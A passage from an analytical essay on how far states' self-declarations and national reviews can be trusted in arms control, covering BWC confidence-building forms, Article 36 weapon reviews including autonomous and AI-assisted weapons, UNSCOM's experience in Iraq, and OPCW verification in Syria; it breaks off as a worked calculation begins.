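The consequences were slight. The attacks of 11 September came a week after the story, and allied governments told the Acronym Institute privately that sympathy had overshadowed their anger. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, considered American unwillingness to open these projects to international scrutiny another reason the United States rejected the draft inspection protocol that July. If so, the secrecy did more damage than the gap in the forms, because it helped prevent inspections that might have exposed similar gaps in other countries'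 declarations. The United States put its CBM declaration online in 2004, which at least let outsiders look for omissions.

### American findings on Russia, North Korea, China and Iran

The most detailed public claims about other states' omissions come from the U.S. government, which must report to Congress each year on which countries are keeping their arms control agreements. The State Department's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025), which covers 2024, uses "violation" where the government has concluded that a country broke an agreement and "concern" where the facts or the law remain uncertain. The department cites the CBMs as part of its case for each of the four countries it examines under the BWC.

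| | CBMs filed | What is missing, according to the State Department | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | Every year | Its military biological sites, and a full account of the Soviet programme | Violation: has an offensive programme |
| North Korea | Once, in 1990, with nothing to report | Any mention of its programme | Violation: has an offensive programme |
| China | Every year since 1989 | Its past offensive programme, and research on marine toxins | Concern |
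| Iran | Twice since 2011, both incomplete | Details of its defensive studies | Concern |

The case against China's declarations mainly concerns past work. The State Department assesses that China had an offensive programme from the 1950s until at least the late 1980s, produced agents at sites in Beijing and Lingbao, and reportedly weaponized anthrax, plague and several other diseases and toxins. China joined the treaty in 1984, so on this account the programme continued for several years after it joined. China has never identified the two sites or disclosed any offensive work on its forms, and by 1998 it had declared only a past defensive programme. The department says it cannot determine whether China destroyed what it had.

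China has said little in response. In 2022, its officials refused to meet their American counterparts on the subject for the second year running, according to The Washington Times (2022). If the American account is right, the omission is concealment, though the concealed activity may have ended more than thirty years ago. Unlike in the Soviet and South African cases, no defector or truth commission has made the evidence public, so outsiders largely have to take the accusation on trust.

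The United States also accuses North Korea of concealment. North Korea filed a blank return while allegedly running a weapons programme. Iran's case is less clear. Its earlier forms denied that it had a biodefence programme but mentioned "some defensive studies", and the department can't easily tell its permitted research from work that the treaty would ban. Iran's sparse returns could be due to neglect as easily as secrecy.

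These are one government's judgements of its rivals, based largely on unpublished intelligence, and some of the findings appear only in secret annexes. The Federation of American Scientists' *The State Department's Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game* criticised an earlier edition for offering little evidence. Readers can also infer little from a country's absence, because coverage varies between editions. The 2018 edition had a BWC entry only for Russia, and the entries for other countries returned the following year (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, 2019). In the same State Department report, the United States also assesses itself and finds that it complies with all of its arms control obligations.

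Independent specialists share the American suspicion about Russia but are less certain. Leitenberg wrote in 2014 that there was no way of knowing whether the closed military laboratories were continuing an offensive programme. Zilinskas thought in 2016 that elements of the Soviet programme survived and might become the basis of a new one. Russia denies having a stockpile or doing any illegal development, according to NTI's *Russia Biological Overview*. The American accusation of 1984 turned out to be correct, which is a reason to take the present one seriously, but that precedent can't replace access to the laboratories.

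The findings have led to little apart from sanctions on Russia. In May 2024 the United States sanctioned three Russian government entities that it linked to chemical and biological weapons programmes, along with four companies that supported such entities. It held no talks that year with Russia or Iran about their compliance with the BWC. It raised China's interest in toxins, but at a meeting on the chemical weapons treaty.

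The forms do serve some purpose, because a written declaration commits a government to a version of events, and a reader with other evidence can then hold the government to it. Isla and Hunger accepted that states with something to hide would not be persuaded to report, but expected them to stand out once everybody else did. That might work for North Korea, but it would not have worked for the Soviet Union, which filed more regularly than most of the treaty's supporters, or for China.

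### Whether the ban has held

Even so, biological weapons have not spread as widely as people once feared. Over the past century, 23 states had, probably had or possibly had a programme, and most of these programmes were small, unsophisticated and often short-lived. The United States now publicly accuses two countries of having one. Leitenberg finds that virtually no proliferation resulted from the collapse of the Soviet programme, which was the largest. When accused, Russia denies having biological weapons instead of claiming a right to them, which suggests that the ban still has some influence.

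It is hard to credit the declarations with much of the fall in active biological weapons programmes. The number of programmes probably peaked at about eight in 1990, fifteen years after the treaty came into force and three years after states began exchanging declarations. By 1998 only five states had declared a past offensive programme, and four of them gave end dates before the treaty came into force: Canada in 1956, the United Kingdom in 1957, the United States in 1969 and France in 1973. The fifth, Russia, admitted its programme only after a defection and two years of foreign pressure. South Africa's programme, Project Coast, ended in 1995, a year after apartheid ended.

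The weapons' limited military usefulness may explain more. After two decades of heavy investment, the Soviet Union had bomblets and spray tanks for aircraft that could reach no part of the United States except Alaska. Leitenberg found no evidence that it had a germ warhead for its long-range missiles. A government with less money and fewer scientists might reasonably have decided that such weapons weren't worth developing, whatever its neighbours declared.

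The best hint that the information exchange affected a violator comes from the Politburo documents. In November 1986, two months after BWC members agreed to exchange information, Soviet officials were discussing a proposal to destroy their stockpiles while keeping the rest of the programme. The prospect of more openness may have made the stockpiles look like a liability, though Leitenberg does not draw that connection, and destruction apparently did not begin until late 1989, around the time Pasechnik defected.

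The forms are meant to remove suspicion, so their value depends on how often suspicion leads a state to start or keep a weapons programme. After President Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969, American agencies used a double agent to feed Moscow false reports that the United States was secretly continuing its programme. They stopped in 1971, shortly before the Soviet Union expanded its own programme. If suspicion drove that expansion, the false reports should have been a powerful cause. Leitenberg interviewed former Soviet officials and scientists and concluded that the reports had made no difference, although the documents he obtained don't mention them.

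Suspicion may matter more to smaller states with hostile neighbours. One of them might have decided against a weapons programme because a neighbour's declaration reassured it. Nobody can rule this out, because such a decision would leave no trace. But the government would have had to read the declaration, and few of the officials polled in Geneva regularly looked at other countries' forms.

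## National reviews of new weapons: how many states do them and what they stop

When the Pentagon defended its secret germ projects in 2001, it said they had gone through legal review. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires its parties to do this kind of internal review for new weapons, starting while they are still studying or developing them. Buchan explains in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (2026) that a state must not field a weapon that would be unlawful in all circumstances. If a weapon would be unlawful only in some circumstances, the state can still field it with restrictions on how its forces use it.

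The duty also covers the "means" and "methods" of warfare. A means is equipment that isn't itself a weapon but directly affects what a force can attack, such as a surveillance system that helps pick targets. A method is a way of using weapons, such as high-altitude bombing. The protocol defines none of these terms, and governments still disagree about what they mean.

The article leaves nearly everything else to the state. A standing committee, a single official or even a battlefield commander can do the review, provided they know enough international law. *Implementing Article 36 Weapon Reviews in the Light of Increasing Autonomy* (Boulanin, 2015) describes the reviews as national procedures with no international oversight and no established standards. States can keep the results to themselves, and the article sets no penalty for skipping a review. Laurent Gisel of the ICRC pointed out,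 at a meeting described in UNODA's *Side event shines a light on the benefits of voluntary information sharing* (2024), that members of the protocol must share any laws and regulations they adopt to apply it. These rules could show how a state organises its reviews, but not what the reviewers found, and a state that has adopted no rules has nothing to share.

The ICRC's *Status of the Protocols Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 1949* (2024) lists 174 members of the protocol as of June 2024. The United States and Israel have not joined, but both review their weapons. The United States does so as a matter of policy and denies that reviews are required by customary law, which can bind a state that has not joined a treaty. Israel has called reviews the best way for a state to make sure it uses only lawful weapons, but it has not accepted a duty to conduct them either. The ICRC argues that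 every state already has this duty, because the Geneva Conventions oblige states to ensure respect for the laws of war. Buchan agrees but considers the duty narrower than the one in Article 36, since it would require a review only before a weapon enters service and only against the laws of war.

### How many states review their weapons

Nobody knows how many states do these reviews, because researchers can usually count only those whose governments have described their procedures.

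Around 2005, a lawyer with 30 years' experience of preparing weapon reviews published a count of the states that conduct them. Later figures come from Article 36, a British campaign group that shares its name with the treaty provision, and from the *SIPRI Compendium on Article 36 Reviews* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017), which used a questionnaire sent to governments. Patrick Griffiths gave another in *Keeping up with conflict*, an article on the Australian defence policy site The Strategist.

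| Date | Number of states | What the number covers |
|---|---|---|
| About 2005 | 9 | Members of the protocol with a formal, full-time programme, out of 166 members |
| 2016 | Fewer than 30 | States known to have a national review process |
| 2017 | 9 | States whose procedures SIPRI described from their own answers, including the United States |
| 2019 | Fewer than 20 | Countries worldwide known to conduct reviews |

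Buchan still relied on the 2019 figure in 2026, which suggests that nobody has made a new count. If that figure includes the United States and Israel, at most 17 of the protocol's 174 members are known to carry out the reviews it requires of all of them. That is about 10%, compared with the 54% of BWC members that had filed a declaration by mid-August 2025. The comparison makes the BWC look somewhat better than it should, because the UN counts every form it receives, while reviews that states never mention are not counted.

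The table doesn't show a trend, because "fewer than 30" and "fewer than 20" are both upper limits, and having a review process is a looser standard than conducting reviews. For the 2017 figure, SIPRI was collecting examples that other states could copy, not taking a census, and it relied on what governments told it. The United States, which planned to publish its own answers, asked to see how SIPRI characterised them. The nine states don't include Russia, China or France, although France had attended a SIPRI seminar two years earlier at which states shared their experience of reviews.

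Counting formal programmes can also miss states that review informally. Germany set up a permanent steering group for reviews only in March 2015, but had reviewed weapons before that in a different format. A count can also wrongly include a government whose review committee seldom meets. Outsiders would find that error harder to detect, since hardly any state publishes its reviews.

The number of states that review new weapons has probably risen a little since 2019. Rain Liivoja, a law professor who has taken part in UN talks on autonomous weapons, reports in the Lieber Institute's *AWS Legal Review Series* that Estonia and Finland have formalised their procedures and that France has issued instructions for its reviewers. Even so, he writes that only a "handful" of states appear to carry out reviews. Experts from eight states met in Sydney in April 2024 to discuss the reviews, and the organisers'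 summary, reposted by the legal blog barnoldlaw as *Weapons* (2024), calls the practice "far from universal".

How much this matters depends on which weapons the states without reviews acquire. Liivoja notes that for simple weapons, even rudimentary legal advice at the time of purchase might be enough. An official can tell without a committee that a device is an anti-personnel mine and that the country has signed the treaty banning them. A small state that buys only rifles and lorries may therefore break the letter of Article 36 without much danger to anyone. The same reasoning does not apply to a state that develops its own missiles or buys armed drones.

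### How a review works in Britain and the United States

Britain reviews new weapons as part of its process for buying equipment. In 2016, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *UK Weapon Reviews*, lawyers reviewed a weapon at three points: when the ministry decided to spend money on developing a capability, when it committed to buying a particular piece of equipment, and when the finished equipment entered service. The first review is probably the most useful, because refusing a weapon becomes more expensive with every year of development.

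Other events, such as a new use for old equipment, could also trigger a British review. The ministry reviewed weapons that an ally had already approved, since the two countries might have accepted different treaties or might interpret the same one differently. If troops needed something urgently, the lawyers could give their answer orally and write it up later. They also kept a record when they decided that an item, such as a new tactical radio, did not need a review. The ministry calls these records "non-reviews". They address a weakness of self-assessment, since a decision not to look at something usually leaves no trace. But the records are internal, so they help only people inside the government.

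The American system is looser. The U.S. Department of Defense (2017) told SIPRI that it had no single review mechanism. Its policy required an authorised lawyer to review every weapon the department intended to acquire, and the army, navy and air force each had their own rules for these reviews. The policy did not specifically require reviews of new methods of warfare, although lawyers often considered them when reviewing a weapon. The department warned that some of the rules it cited might change, so this description may be out of date.

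The two countries also place their reviewers in different parts of government. The British reviewers work at a defence ministry think tank outside the three services' chains of command. It has one lawyer from each service, so a naval lawyer who doubts a missile does not report to an admiral who wants it. But the lawyers normally stay for only three years, and presumably then continue their careers in the service they came from. In the United States, the top lawyers of the army and navy review their own service's weapons, and the air force's top lawyer reviews most of its weapons. The department described the lawyers' job as supporting the larger acquisition process. Reviewers in both countries work for the government that wants the weapon, and the American reviewers generally work for the service that wants it.

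Next the lawyers need evidence. British procurement teams had to hand over all relevant documents as soon as they were available, including results from trials and live firing or computer models. The reviewer listed these documents in footnotes so that later readers could see the evidence for the conclusion. The reviewer then sent a draft to the procurement team to confirm that the technical description was correct and complete. A second lawyer checked and signed the final version.

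The US Navy asked for a memorandum in plain language that listed all the weapon's parts and explained how it worked and exactly how forces would use it. The memorandum also had to describe the weapon's effects on the human body and compare its accuracy with similar weapons that lawyers had already reviewed. The army's written rules required only a general description of the weapon, its mission and its intended effects, though its lawyers could ask for more.

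Lawyers can't review a weapon without engineers, but the engineers who know it best are often the ones trying to get it approved. If they leave out a bad test, the reviewer may have no way of knowing. Some countries partly address this problem. Boulanin and Verbruggen report that Belgium's review commission can run its own tests if it considers them necessary and possible, and that Germany's steering group can ask for expertise from outside the armed forces.

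The American lawyers then ask three questions. Does the weapon belong to a class that a treaty or custom has banned, such as lasers designed to blind people? Is its intended use calculated to cause superfluous injury? Is it inherently indiscriminate? If all three answers are no, they look for rules that restrict how forces may use that type of weapon, such as those on mines.

Suppose a new guided artillery shell lands within a few metres of its target in trials. It would pass review, because no treaty bans such shells and its wounds resemble those from existing ones. An officer who fired it into a crowded market would still commit a crime, but the American review generally leaves targeting to the people who plan each attack. A finding of "lawful" therefore means that forces can use the weapon lawfully, but doesn't establish that they will.

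Some other states' reviews cover more than the American questions do, and some cover less. Boulanin adds two tests that the American questions leave out. One is whether the weapon would do widespread, long-term and severe damage to the environment. The other, for cases where no specific rule applies, is whether it would offend against "the principles of humanity" or "the dictates of public conscience". Britain, Sweden and Switzerland see value in considering human rights law, because soldiers sometimes do police work. Britain and Sweden also consider how the law may change, which can keep them from buying a weapon that a later treaty bans, while Belgium considers only existing law. Germany, which has no nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, excludes them from its reviews because it reads the protocol as applying only to conventional weapons. Two honest reviewers with the same data could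 therefore reach different conclusions about the same weapon.

Whether a negative answer stops the purchase also varies.

| | What the reviewers produce | Its effect |
|---|---|---|
| Belgium | Advice to the chief of defence | Not binding, but usually followed |
| Germany | A legal assessment | Binding unless overruled |
| Netherlands | An opinion for the defence minister | The minister's decision binds the armed forces |
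| United States | A legal opinion on the acquisition | Buying an unlawful weapon would breach department policy |

In the United States, the reviewing lawyer alone generally can't attach conditions to an approval, but can recommend training or rules on use. The British Ministry of Defence calls its reviews legal advice and says they may record limits on a weapon's use. It doesn't explain what would happen if a procurement team or a minister disagreed with the advice.

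### What reviews have stopped

The best evidence that reviews change anything comes from the Netherlands, whose review commission dates from 1978. According to Boulanin and Verbruggen, the commission can approve a weapon, approve it with conditions or reject it. By 2017 it had attached conditions or restrictions to all but a very few of the weapons and types of ammunition it had reviewed. These went into operating instructions or directives from the chief of defence, which bind the armed forces.

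If that account is literally true, the commission never rejects a weapon outright. It does refuse weapons, but it tells the officials concerned early enough for them to withdraw the request or propose another weapon. This is sensible for everyone involved, but it means the files would contain few rejections even if the commission had turned down dozens of weapons. Anyone who counted those rejections would badly underestimate its influence.

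The commission seldom approves a weapon without conditions, but the Dutch description gives no examples of them, so it is unclear how much difference they made. Some may have been demanding, such as a ban on using a munition near houses, while others may have repeated what the law already required of any soldier.

Belgium's military academy fired "non-lethal" projectiles at stand-ins for the human body and built computer models of the impact. The Belgian commission used this work to suggest ways to use the weapons lawfully and to recommend guidelines for users, especially on safe distances. The review seems to have produced a restriction that depended on technical evidence and that soldiers could apply.

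Germany's steering group for weapons reviews can reach a conclusive decision on legal grounds alone in only a small number of cases, such as when a weapon falls under an absolute ban. In most cases, it supplies criteria for a purchasing decision that also depends on politics, money and military need.

The earliest American review outcome that the U.S. Department of Defense cites is an approval from the First World War, when the army's lawyers declared its new armour-piercing ammunition lawful. According to an army history from 1920, pilots still hesitated to use it because they feared what the Germans would do if they captured them with it. The legal opinion may well have been right, but it came from the army that wanted to use the ammunition, and the pilots had no reason to think it would sway their captors.

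Public examples of specific weapons that a review has stopped are hard to find. In 2016, the campaign group Article 36 reported little evidence that reviews had prevented states from adopting problematic weapons. The ICRC has recommended that states consider sharing the result when a weapon fails a review, but Article 36 found no sign that any state had done so.

That absence is only weak evidence that reviews are useless. The Dutch practice shows how a refusal can disappear, and reviews may also have an effect before they take place. Robert in den Bosch, a Dutch ambassador, told the UN disarmament office's meeting in October 2024 that manufacturers design their products around the results of state reviews. If so, some unlawful weapons never reach review. But a reviewer who approved everything would leave the same public record, and defence ministries have an obvious interest in people believing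 that reviews work.

Secrecy prevents outsiders from settling the question. Reviews contain details of a weapon's performance that an enemy could use, and sometimes a manufacturer's trade secrets. The Netherlands gives access only to government employees who need it. Belgium does not classify its reviews but restricts them in much the same way, and Germany decides case by case. Buchan accepts that the security concerns are legitimate but thinks secrecy can make reviews uneven in rigour and leave outsiders doubting whether states do them properly, or at all.

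Governments have become more willing to describe their procedures. Britain held what it called the first international forum on weapon reviews in 2015, with 14 states as the main participants, and Australia convened expert meetings in 2023, 2024 and 2025. At the last of these, in Geneva, government experts again presented their national practices voluntarily, according to *Progressing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025). The UN disarmament office planned to open an online portal for such information in 2025. This helps states that want to set up a review system. But a published procedure describes what reviewers are supposed to do, and doesn't show whether they have ever refused a weapon.

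### Why AI weapons are hard to review

Autonomous weapons can select and attack targets without further human input. Armed forces also use AI to advise people who make the decision themselves, and reviewers first have to decide whether Article 36 covers such software.

Buchan discusses Lavender, an Israeli system that combines data to mark suspected members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad as possible targets. Human analysts check its suggestions and officers make the final decision. Buchan still counts it as a means of warfare because it helps choose whom to attack, so a party to the protocol would have to review a similar system. Britain's procedure expressly covers software that processes target data. The United States reviews only weapons and weapon systems, so it might not review a similar program unless the program was an integral part of a weapon.

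Once a review begins, the main difficulty is predicting how the weapon will behave. Buchan gives several reasons why a reviewer can't assume that an AI system will behave next year as it did in last year's trials, as a shell usually will. Developers often can't explain why a system that uses neural networks acts as it does, so a good test record at telling combatants from civilians may be "more luck than judgement". The training data may be biased, incomplete or artificial, and the system may behave unpredictably in places unlike any it has encountered before. A system that goes on learning in service can develop behaviour that nobody tested. An enemy can also deceive an AI system, for instance by altering a school bus's appearance so that the system classifies it as a military transport.

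A weapon can pass every test and still make many mistakes in use. If a targeting system examines 300 civilians in trials and never mistakes one for a combatant, that is decent evidence that its error rate is no higher than about 1%, because a system with a 1% error rate would have only about a 5% chance of a clean run (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05). But at that rate, a system that scanned 10,000 civilians in a city would mark about 100 of them as combatants. The calculation also assumes that the civilians in the trial resembled those in the city, which the reviewer can't take for granted.

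Larger and more varied trials would help, but they are expensive. Boulanin concluded from a 2015 seminar with six governments that testing autonomous weapons and assessing the risk of losing control of them would require considerable technical and financial resources. Boulanin thought this gave states a strong reason to share methods and reduce costs. These demands also give a small country that buys an autonomous weapon a reason to rely on the seller's tests, even though the seller is not neutral.

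Lawyers disagree about when an AI system needs a second review. Australia's official guide calls for reviews throughout the life of an autonomous weapon, including while it is in service. Buchan would require a new one only after a material change. Defensive software that gains the ability to attack an enemy's networks would need a new review, but a drone made lighter to save fuel would not. Buchan's test works well when people make the changes, because somebody has to order and pay for them. A system that learns in service can change without anyone deciding to alter it, so the armed forces would have to keep testing it to find out whether the change was material. *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* (2025) uses cyber weapons, which also evolve after their first use, as a guide to when a new review is needed.

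Buchan still sees a use for reviews, but would require technical experts to satisfy the reviewers that a system is explainable, predictable and secure. If they can't, the reviewers could restrict the system to defensive use or to stable environments, or insist on direct human control at all times. If such limits were impossible or inadequate, the reviewers could decide that the armed forces must not use the weapon. Buchan also wants reviews to go beyond approving or rejecting a weapon and help commanders understand how to use a complicated system lawfully.

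The legal reasoning is sound but hard to act on, because a lawyer would have to tell a ministry that an expensive system with an excellent test record can't go into service when nobody can explain why it works. American reviewers generally can't impose even a condition on their own, so they would be poorly placed to insist. The Dutch commission looks better suited because it often attaches conditions and the minister's decision binds the armed forces.

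### The argument over relying on reviews

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. From early on, several states proposed wider and better national reviews as a response. They argued that existing law already covers new weapons, so states should apply it properly and share what they learn. One state called reviews a process developed "exactly for situations like the one we are now facing".

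The proposal aroused suspicion partly because of who was making it. The states that spoke most about reviews were at first firmly against any new binding rules, as Liivoja recalls in the Lieber Institute series. Supporters of a ban could reasonably see the proposal as a way to avoid one.

In 2016 the campaign group Article 36, a founding member of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, argued against relying on national reviews of autonomous weapons. It said that only the states thinking of acquiring these weapons would review them, in secret if they chose, and that other governments would have no formal way to object. Few states had review procedures, and many of those relied on small teams made up largely of lawyers. The group also feared that each approval would make the next easier, until states had accepted a large change in warfare without discussing it as a whole.

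Its best argument is that the law itself is unsettled, because states have not agreed how much human control over a weapon is necessary. Reviewers can check a shell against a settled rule on indiscriminate weapons, but they have no agreed standard for deciding whether an autonomous drone is under enough human control. Twenty countries could review the same drone conscientiously and reach several different answers, and more reviews would not bring those answers closer together. The ICRC, which has done more than most to promote reviews, likewise said that states could not leave such questions "solely" to them.

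Liivoja argues that states need not choose between reviews and new rules, because new rules would have little effect without effective reviews. If states agreed to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons, for example, they would still need national reviews to determine whether a given weapon was unpredictable. This seems right, and it is a good reply to those who would dismiss reviews altogether, but it does not address the campaigners' complaint about disclosure. If a treaty set a clear standard but left each state to apply it in secret, states would still be assessing themselves, though against a better rule.

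In 2019 the convention's members endorsed a principle on reviews that closely follows the wording of Article 36 but refers to each state's own obligations, to accommodate states outside the protocol. In 2023 the expert group adopted by consensus a report that went further, listing matters that reviewers of autonomous weapons should consider, including technical performance, intended use and types of target. Its only statement on openness was that exchanging good practices "could enhance" reviews. According to the Lieber Institute's *State Submissions on the Legal Review of AWS and Possible Good Practices*, researchers drew 18 points for discussion from states' submissions to the talks, on themes including the independence of reviewers and the modifications that should trigger a new review.

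A draft text on autonomous weapons introduced its provisions on preventing harm with the phrase "in addition to their legal obligations". In its *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026), Human Rights Watch asked for the phrase to be removed because weapon reviews are already a legal obligation for many states. In August the ICRC (2026) called for specific prohibitions in a binding instrument, including one on autonomous weapons that target people directly. Such a rule would make reviews easier, because it is much simpler to establish what a weapon is designed to target than whether a human has enough control over it.

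The expert group finished its work on 5 September with a weakened report, though a record number of states supported negotiations on binding rules, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). In November the members of the convention agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules, ABC News reported in *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 members could block that accord too.

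## Declarations that inspectors check

Neither the BWC nor Article 36 gives outsiders a right to check what a state reports about itself. Iraq had to accept such checks after its defeat in the 1991 Gulf War. That April, the UN Security Council ordered it to declare its chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. Inspectors from a new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), would then check the declaration and supervise the destruction of anything banned. They had authority to go anywhere at any time, and an oil embargo gave Iraq a strong reason to satisfy them.

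### Iraq's biological weapons

Iraq replied that it had no biological weapons. In May 1991 it listed several sites that worked with microbes or had equipment for growing them. It did not disclose that it had used four of these sites in a weapons programme, which it later admitted, according to UNMOVIC's *Biological Weapons Programme of Iraq* (2005), a history by the body that replaced UNSCOM.

UNSCOM also asked Iraq for the information that BWC members exchange every year. Iraq's answer described Salman Pak, a site near Baghdad, as a laboratory that tested food and drink for contamination, according to the bulletin article *Iraqi CBW Armament and the UN Special Commission* (1991). Within months, on-site inspection showed that this declaration was false. When the first biological inspectors arrived that August, officials told them that scientists there had done military research on germs until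 the previous autumn.

Iraq's main germ factory, Al Hakam, was harder to expose. Iraq said the plant, in the desert about 60 km from Baghdad, would make vaccines or animal feed. Before any inspectors came, Iraqi staff decontaminated the production sites, removed records and prepared cover stories. UNSCOM first visited Al Hakam in September 1991, and a laboratory found no trace of weapons agents in its samples. The inspectors noticed air-defence units, bunker-like buildings and a weak economic case for the plant. But its safety equipment seemed too poor for work with dangerous germs, and it didn't occur to them that the Iraqis might have accepted the risk. UN members gave UNSCOM intelligence about suspicious sites, but none of it named Al Hakam, and none of the sites that inspectors visited because of it had played any part in the programme.

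Purchase records eventually exposed Iraq's deception. In 1988 it had imported nearly 39 tonnes of growth media, the nutrients in which microbes multiply, which it said were for diagnostic tests in hospitals. UNSCOM (1995) pointed out that Iraqi hospitals used less than 200 kg a year, so this was almost two centuries' supply of a product guaranteed for four or five years. It came in drums of 25 to 100 kg, though hospitals buy packets of a kilogram or less because the powder spoils once opened.

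UNSCOM could find only 22 tonnes. Iraq said the other 17 had gone to regional hospitals, where rioters destroyed all of it and the paperwork after the war. By this account, none had gone to regions without riots. Iraq produced documents to support the story, then admitted that it had "recreated" them.

Foreign companies also confirmed that Iraq had tried to buy virulent strains of anthrax and a specialised air filtration system for the laboratories at Al Hakam. Iraq denied both orders. It could scrub a fermenter before an inspection, but it couldn't select or alter the records that suppliers kept abroad.

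In March 1995 Iraq still described a small defensive research programme with ten staff. On 1 July it admitted making biological weapons agents in large quantities, but denied putting them into weapons. On 7 August Hussein Kamel, the general who had run many of the secret programmes, fled to Jordan. Ten days later Iraq withdrew the declaration it had submitted that month and said it had filled 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads with the agents, according to UNSCOM's *Report of the Secretary-General on the status of the implementation* (1995). It blamed Kamel for hiding the information. On 20 August an Iraqi minister directed the inspectors to a farm, where they found more than half a million pages of documents, most of them about the nuclear programme, in a locked chicken house.

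The inspectors got Iraq's first admission five weeks before Kamel defected, by showing that Iraq's account of its purchases made no sense. But they knew nothing for certain about the weapons until he left, and they had also missed two of the factories. One was a vaccine plant at Al Dawrah, which had made some 5,400 litres of concentrated botulinum toxin in about two months before the war. Inspectors visited it from 1991 to 1995 and recognised that it could make weapons agents, but concluded that it was legitimate because they saw no changes to its original design.

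In October 1991, UN chemical weapons inspectors supervised the destruction of dozens of empty bombs that Iraq had built to carry biological agents. UNMOVIC says the inspectors did not understand what the black stripes on the casings meant, or why some of the bombs had a different coating inside.

UNSCOM later acknowledged in its *Letter dated 27 January 1999 from the Permanent Representatives of the Netherlands* (1999) that Iraq had "very substantially misled" it for four years. Its earlier favourable findings had generally relied on taking Iraq's declarations at face value, and an inspector who does that adds little to self-assessment.

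Iraq's declarations were still unreliable even after 1995. An expert panel found the September 1997 version "incomplete, inadequate and technically flawed", according to the Acronym Institute. But inspections did seem to change Iraq's behavior. UN inspectors found no evidence that it resumed biological weapons work after 1991, and Kamel and other senior Iraqis told them that the inspections had been a deterrent.

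Iraq's missile programme allows a rough comparison of its behaviour with and without monitoring. UNMOVIC's *Observations and Lessons Learned* describes banned projects that Iraq concealed in 1992 and 1993 and stopped once the monitoring system was working. Iraq did banned missile work again between 1999 and 2002, while the inspectors were out of the country. This is better evidence that monitoring changed behaviour than anyone has for the BWC forms, although sanctions were also in force and the inspectors were partly assessing their own work.

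### The Chemical Weapons Convention

Few states will accept inspection on the terms that the Security Council imposed on Iraq, so the Chemical Weapons Convention is a better guide to what states will agree to freely. It has been in force since 1997, has 193 members and bans chemical weapons completely. Members must declare any chemical weapons they hold and destroy them in front of inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW).

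Members must also file annual declarations on their civilian chemical industry, because many ingredients of chemical weapons have ordinary uses. The treaty sorts the chemicals of concern into three lists, or schedules, from those with almost no use outside weapons to those that industry makes in bulk. Inspectors routinely visit some of the declared plants. Governments must pass these duties on to companies. In the United States, commercial plants whose activity exceeds set thresholds must report every year and admit inspectors, according to the U.S. State Department.

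Members are legally required to file these declarations, whereas it is disputed whether they must file BWC forms, yet many declarations arrive late. For 2025, 72 members filed by the deadline of 31 March 2026, including six that declared they had nothing to report. OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026) records that 76 members filed on time for 2024 and that the total had reached 101 a year later. Of the 25 late declarations, 12 came within a month of the deadline, while Kuwait's came almost a year after it.

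The chemical treaty's legal duty to declare and its staff of inspectors seem to help with punctuality, but they don't guarantee it. In 2026, 37% of its members filed on time, compared with 35% of the BWC's in 2025. That comparison understates the chemical treaty's punctuality, because many of its members have no relevant industry and so nothing to report. Of the 90 that reported relevant activity for 2024, 69 (77%) filed on time, though that rate leaves out any state that had something to declare and never filed.

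A bigger difference is that a government that declares a chemical plant, unlike one that files a BWC form, has to allow for a visit from inspectors, who will compare the declaration with the plant and its records.

Routine inspectors go only to declared plants. To cover other sites, the treaty lets any member demand a challenge inspection of any site in another member's territory, which the OPCW carries out at short notice. The accused state can't refuse, and the OPCW's governing council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters majority.

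No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention has ever demanded a challenge inspection. A state that did so would be publicly accusing another, might have to reveal intelligence, and would be embarrassed if the inspectors found nothing. The BWC officials who kept quiet about South Africa's declaration had similar reasons. The power to demand an inspection may still deter some cheating, but after it has gone unused for almost thirty years, a government with something to hide could reasonably discount it.

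### Syria's declaration

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, under threat of American air strikes, after a sarin attack killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and other countries helped to ship them out and destroy them by the following year. Later events made this less of a success for declarations than it first appeared.

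OPCW staff soon found that Syria's declaration didn't match other evidence, such as their own samples. Syria amended it many times without resolving the discrepancies, and the OPCW never accepted it as complete. In September 2013 the OPCW's council had ordered monthly reports on the elimination of the programme. *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (May 2026) is one of these reports.

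Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, and the new authorities let the inspectors work. By January 2026 the OPCW again had a continuous presence in Syria. One of its teams had interviewed former chemical weapons experts and collected six samples and more than 6,000 documents, according to Global Issues' *Syria signals renewed cooperation on chemical weapons destruction* (2026).

The OPCW's director-general, Sabrina Dallafior, told members that in August inspectors verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs that Assad's government had never declared (Asharq Al-Awsat, *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons*, 2026). This was the first such destruction since 2014, according to Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026). By mid-October Syria had handed over about 100,000 documents, according to the Syrian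 state news agency (Jeles, *Syria submits 100,000 documents on deposed regime’s chemical program*, 2026). On 26 November the agency announced the destruction of a first chemical missile under OPCW verification (Shatta, *La Syrie démantèle l’héritage des armes chimiques*, 2026). The new government has an obvious interest in exposing the old one, but inspectors have independently confirmed the bombs.

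For a decade, inspectors could tell that Syria's declaration was wrong, but not what was missing from it. As in Iraq, the details came out after a political event that the inspectors had not caused. Still, the inspectors had kept the question open. Russia's five-page account of the Soviet germ programme also fell well short of the truth, but under the BWC nobody has the job of rejecting it.

### How much a clean report is worth

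A simple calculation shows why the inspectors' check matters much more than the declaration form. The numbers are invented, since nobody knows the real ones for any weapons treaty.

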